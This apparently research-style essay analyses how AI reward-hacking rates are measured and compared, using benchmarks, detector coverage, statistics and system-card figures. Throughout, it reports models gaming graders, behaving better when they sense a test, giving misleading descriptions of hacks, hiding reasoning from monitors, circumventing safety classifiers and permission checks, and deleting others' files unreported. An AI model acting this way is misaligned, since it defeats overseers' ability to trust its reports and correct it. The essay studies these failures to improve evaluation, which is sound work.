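A low hack rate can have many explanations, as in the case of Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post of 11 November, reports results from running the model on an unfinished benchmark of planted opportunities to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-best model. Nearly all the cheating occurred in two of the benchmark's environments. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

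The author then added one line to the prompt of an environment in which Fable 5.2 did cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 did worse on a task with flaws that nobody had planted. The task, from Terminal-Bench 4.0, was to speed up a graph-matching program. peralice raised the target score so that honest work would not easily reach it. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured, and tuned its code to the evaluation data. It seems to the author that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

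If that impression is right, the benchmark overstates the improvement even without any migration. In an invented example, Opus 5.5 commits 30 hacks using openings like the planted ones and another 30 by exploiting weak graders. Fable 5.2 commits 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second. A benchmark with only planted openings would show a 67% fall, although total hacking fell by 33%.

Several explanations fit the results, and more than one could be true.

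| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 is less inclined to hack in general | It also hacks less than Opus 5.5 on flaws that nobody planted, when nothing suggests a test |
| It avoids only exploits that resemble the planted ones | It hacks less on familiar planted types but not on new ones, whatever it believes about testing |
| It behaves better when it recognises a test | It hacks more when the same opening appears in what looks like ordinary work |
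| It takes the added line as a warning | A request not to cheat, with no mention of a test, works equally well |
| It disguises its hacks better | Close reading of unflagged runs turns up more hacks by Fable 5.2 than by Opus 5.5 |

A real improvement is quite plausible, because the rate was close to zero in almost every environment and none of the prompts in those environments included the added line. Even if the improvement is limited to obvious exploits, users will benefit on real tasks that contain similar exploits. The main evidence against a general improvement is a single flawed task and the author's impression of the model's other behaviour.

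The effect of the added line supports the idea that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test. But this would explain the low rates elsewhere only if the model also recognised the other planted tests without being told. That is possible, since Højmark and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had distinct internal representations of more and less hackable environments. peralice is not certain either, and dropped an earlier title that called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid".

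Anthropic's own tests give some support to this explanation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it documents together with Fable 5.2. A judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped something the model chose to do in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. This seven-percentage-point increase seems too small to explain a threefold difference in cheating, although the audits and the planted tests are very different settings. cheema adds that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

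There is also some evidence of disguise. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic graders had flagged, the flags looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2 described its solutions as legitimate. On closer reading, the numbers in its descriptions differed from the ones in its code in ways that mattered. A hurried human review would have removed real hacks from the count. The graders had flagged these hacks, but the post doesn't establish how many others they missed.

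Varying the prompt further would only partly help to separate these explanations, because a model can treat any statement about testing as a clue to what the evaluators want. Højmark and colleagues saw this with gpt-5.5, which recognised a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

Their fine-tuning method offers a way around the problem. Anthropic could train one copy of Fable 5.2 on documents describing environments like these as tests, and another on documents describing them as ordinary work. If both copies cheated about 10% of the time, test recognition would explain little of the improvement. If the second copy cheated as often as Opus 5.5, test recognition would explain most of the improvement.

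## Comparing models and dates on equal terms

When peralice compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, both models faced the same planted openings and the same graders. Many comparisons don't hold both constant. If two models worked on different tasks, or if evaluators changed their detector between two dates, a difference in hack rates may have nothing to do with the models.

### The same mix of tasks

In this example with invented counts, evaluators run two models 200 times each. The agent can read the scorer in some tasks, as o3 could on RE-Bench, and the scorer is hidden in the others.

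| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible scorer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Hidden scorer | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| All runs | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 61 of 200 (30.5%) |
| Average of the two groups, weighted equally | 27.5% | 21% |

Model 2 hacks less often in both groups, but its overall rate is more than three times as high because 75% of its runs had a visible scorer, compared with 10% of model 1's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A significance test on the overall rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the 21-point gap is much too large to be chance, even though it comes from the different mix of tasks.

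To correct for this, evaluators can average the group rates using the same weights for both models. Weighting the two groups equally gives 27.5% for Model 1 and 21% for Model 2. Evaluators who expect a visible scorer in 10% of real tasks could weight that group at 10% and the other at 90%, which gives 9.5% for Model 1 and 5.8% for Model 2. Model 2 has the lower average whatever the weights, because it has the lower rate in both groups.

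Often neither model has the lower rate in every group, so the ranking depends on how the groups are weighted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited planted bugs in 36% of sequences and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8%, but Sonnet never read the opponent's instructions and Gemini did so in 34.3%. In an average of these two hack types, Sonnet has the lower rate only if bugs get less than about 55% of the weight. The right weights depend on which openings the agents will encounter in use, and this varies between users. Evaluators should therefore publish the rate for each group as well as the average.

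Reweighting also can't make up for missing data. Model 1 had only 20 runs with a visible scorer, so its true hacking rate there could easily be 30% or 70%. Model 2's higher raw rate is misleading, but the 6.5-point gap between the weighted averages has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it doesn't show that model 2 hacks less.

It is better to give every model the same tasks in the first place. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts, which works out at one run per combination. This meant no model could have a higher rate just because it was given more leaky tasks.

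Keeping the tasks the same is harder when comparing results from different dates. Many of the cheats Kouremetis found were web searches for published solutions. More of these solutions tend to appear online over time, so an old benchmark can offer more chances to cheat each year even if nobody edits it. New models may also have seen the tasks in training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check what ways to cheat the tasks contain. The cleanest way to compare two dates is to rerun the old model alongside the new one in the same copy of the environment, which is possible only while the old model is still available.

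### The same detector

Evaluators who have improved their detector since an earlier measurement can compare the two dates in three ways. They can run the old detector on both sets of transcripts, run each date's detector on that date's transcripts, or run the new detector on both sets.

In this invented example, the old and new detectors both flag 90% of type A hacks, but the old one flags no type B hacks and the new one flags 80% of them. In 1,000 runs, last year's model commits 40 type A hacks and 10 type B hacks, and this year's model commits 20 type A and 30 type B.

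| Method | Flags last year | Flags this year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: old detector both years | 36 | 18 | −50% |
| Updated: each year's own detector | 36 | 42 | +17% |
| Rescored: new detector on both sets of transcripts | 44 | 42 | −5% |
| All hacks committed | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The frozen detector applies the same rule to both years, but it misses any growth in hacks that the rule does not catch. In Kouremetis's results, for example, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under stricter prompts, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. A detector that recognised only web searches would have shown an even larger fall.

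Measuring each year with that year's detector finds the most hacks this year, but it hides how much of the change came from the detector. In the example, a flat rate looks like a 17% rise. Developers who improve their monitoring every year and publish only the latest figure could therefore appear to be making no progress when hacking is falling.

Rescoring is usually the best of the three, but it still misses any hack that the new detector doesn't recognise. Old transcripts may also lack evidence that the new detector needs, such as a log of which files the agent opened. And evaluators usually improve a detector by studying recent hacks, so it may recognise this year's hacks better than last year's, which would make hacking appear to rise. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs from both years would help check for this.

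In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own past cybersecurity runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models had reached the production systems of three organisations. That is about two incidents per 100,000 runs. A retrospective search like this counts one kind of incident, so measuring the rate of another kind would mean searching the runs again.

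A single detector can also have different coverage for two models tested on the same day. The Decoder reports that in cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides for itself when to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of forbidden actions in 40% of cases. A detector that read only the reasoning could therefore catch at most 13% of Opus 4.7's cheating and 60% of Sol's. If both models cheated in 10% of runs (an invented figure), the detector would flag at most 1.3% of Opus 4.7's runs and 6% of Sol's. Opus 4.7 would appear far more honest only because it wrote down less.

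Asking the models about their behaviour doesn't solve this. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

### When coverage is uncertain

Evaluators who don't know their detector's coverage can still publish a range for the true rate. Without false alarms, the true rate is the measured rate divided by the coverage. If a detector flags 5% of runs and its coverage is somewhere between 30% and 90%, the true rate is between 5% / 0.9 = 5.6% and 5% / 0.3 = 16.7%. If the detector might also flag up to 2% of honest runs, the lower end drops to about 3.4%.

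If a second model has a measured rate of 10%, its true rate could be anywhere from 11.1% to 33.3%, which overlaps with the first model's range. The second model might hack less than the first if the detector caught 90% of its hacks and only 30% of the first model's. In general, a difference in coverage can reverse the ranking unless the ratio of the higher measured rate to the lower is larger than the ratio of the highest plausible coverage to the lowest. Here plausible coverage runs from 30% to 90%, so one measured rate would have to be more than three times the other. If there is good evidence that coverage is equal for both models, a much smaller gap is enough.

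Coverage matters when comparing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

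If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitors' coverage must have fallen by half, for example from 80% to 40%. Nothing OpenAI reports shows a drop that large. The monitors may also rely on the agent's actions, which are harder to hide than its reasoning. A real improvement is therefore more likely, but the true rate of misbehavior may have fallen by noticeably less than half.

### Repeats are not independent

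Even with the same tasks and a perfect detector, chance can greatly affect scores on a small test. Gray Swan's tracker, which the firm launched in December 2026, is a good example because all 20 models on its reward hacking benchmark face the same scenarios. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

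| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% (interval 1.2–7.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's count of reward hacking includes more than tricks that fool a scorer. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. That would count as recklessness, not reward hacking, on some other benchmarks, so their rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

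Five repeats of one scenario provide less information than single runs of five different scenarios. The repeats share the same opening, instructions and difficulty, so a model that hacks in the first is likely to hack in the others. For example, if a hypothetical test runs 25 scenarios five times each and finds five hacks in the 125 runs, the measured rate is 4%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.3% to 9.1%. But if all five hacks came from one scenario, the test found one hackable scenario in 25, and the 95% interval for the share of similar scenarios that are hackable is about 0.1% to 20%.

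Most real results fall between these extremes. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With 125 runs and five repeats, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 42 effective runs, and a correlation of 1 leaves 25. Scenarios in the same environment may share flaws too, which would reduce the effective number further.

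More repeats give a more precise estimate of how often the model hacks on these 25 scenarios. To estimate how often it would hack on others, evaluators need more scenarios, preferably in new environments.

These problems don't reverse the large differences on the tracker. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5.5. Missed hacks could reverse that ranking only if Gray Swan were catching less than 7% of Opus 5.5's cheating.

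The differences at the top are much less certain. In a scenario with five runs, one hack adds 0.2/25, or 0.8 percentage points, to the average, so GPT-6.2 Astra's whole score could come from a single run. (Some scenarios probably have more than five runs, because otherwise every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 4.1% is not.) The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol could easily change if Gray Swan repeated the test.

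The tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is also weak evidence that the two models cheat equally often. On peralice's benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. The two benchmarks may be consistent, because true rates of 2% for Fable 5.2 and 6% for Opus 5.5 would both fit inside the interval for Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2's interval is probably about as wide.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by subtracting one model's rate from the other's on each scenario and measuring how much the 25 differences vary. This removes the variation that arises because some scenarios elicit more reward hacking from every model. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least compare models by environment or weight the environments differently.

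Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Faisal reports that it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for the public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. There is no sign that this interest has affected the scores, but outsiders can't easily check them while the test items are private.

### What zero hacks means

A model with no observed hacks may still have a true hacking rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hacks in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero hacks in 125 independent runs allows a true rate of up to about 2.4%. If those runs were five repeats each of 25 scenarios, and the repeats always gave the same result, n would effectively be 25 and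 the limit would be about 11%.

The approximation is poor for very small samples. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes an experiment with such samples on OpenAI's Astra. The prompt said the model's ability to play chess was being tested, and a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning. Astra then played five games without using the engine.

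For those five games, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 60% on the cheating rate and the exact calculation gives 45%, so the result doesn't show that Astra rarely cheats under the clearer rule. But it is very strong evidence that the definition mattered. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that the five games without the engine would be the same five that had the definition is about 1 in 53,000.

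In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test it built of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Astra's true rate could still be above zero. Zero in 20 cases would allow a rate of up to 14%, and zero in 1,000 would allow up to 0.3%. OpenAI adds that Sol ran without production safeguards, so if Astra had them, they could account for part of the difference.

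### What developers report

A developer's own reward hacking rates for one model can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on the denominator. In April 2026, Anthropic covered reward hacking in two parts of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on monitoring during training and one on dedicated tests. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Monitoring also flagged attempts to gain extra access, such as opening a command line from a restricted interface, in about 0.2% of episodes.

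A companion page, *Reward Hacking*, covers the tests, which used tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of the coding problems in those tests. This doesn't conflict with the 0.05% from training, which counts only one kind of attempt and is a share of all training episodes rather than of tasks designed to tempt the model.

The tests also show why the prompt has to be the same in both halves of a comparison.

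| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6's rate was 1.8 times that of Mythos Preview under the neutral prompt, and more than 8 times under the prompt against hacking. Both comparisons are fair, and a developer could truthfully advertise either. Comparing Opus 4.6 under the neutral coding prompt with Mythos Preview under the stricter one would show a 25-point fall, from 45.0% to 20.0%. But the stricter prompt alone lowered Opus 4.6's rate by 7.5 points and Mythos Preview's by 17.5, so between 30% and 70% of the fall would come from the prompt, depending on which model's drop is used.

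Later cards use other denominators. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is one response from the model, and a long agent run can contain hundreds, so the share of runs affected could be much higher. If every run had 200 completions and each affected run contained one case, 0.01% of completions would mean 2% of runs.

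The detector in that figure is Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the card's summary gives no estimate of how many cases the monitoring missed. Anthropic does report there that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and it treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic warns that coverage may have changed but doesn't say by how much.

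The headings also change from card to card, which makes it hard to follow one measure over time. The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on reward hacking and lying in training environments but none on impossible tasks. The Mythos 5.2 card has a section on impossible tasks again, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's main comparisons for GPT-6 Astra used a new test and a count of flags relative to an older model. These comparisons between new and older models are useful, but readers can't combine them into a trend unless the test, prompt and detector stay the same.

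### What to publish with a rate

A reader can compare a published hack rate with another one if it comes with these facts:

- the number of runs, scenarios and environments, with the hacks counted separately for each group of tasks
- which runs had an opening, for which hack types, and whether honest work could have passed
- what the evaluators divided by, and whether they counted failed attempts
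- the exact model version, prompt, tools and safeguards
- the detector and its version, with its recall and false-alarm rate for each hack type
- how many unflagged runs people read, and how many hacks they found there
- an interval that allows for repeated runs of the same scenario
- for a comparison over time, the old transcripts rescored with the new detector
- who paid for the evaluation and who could withhold the results
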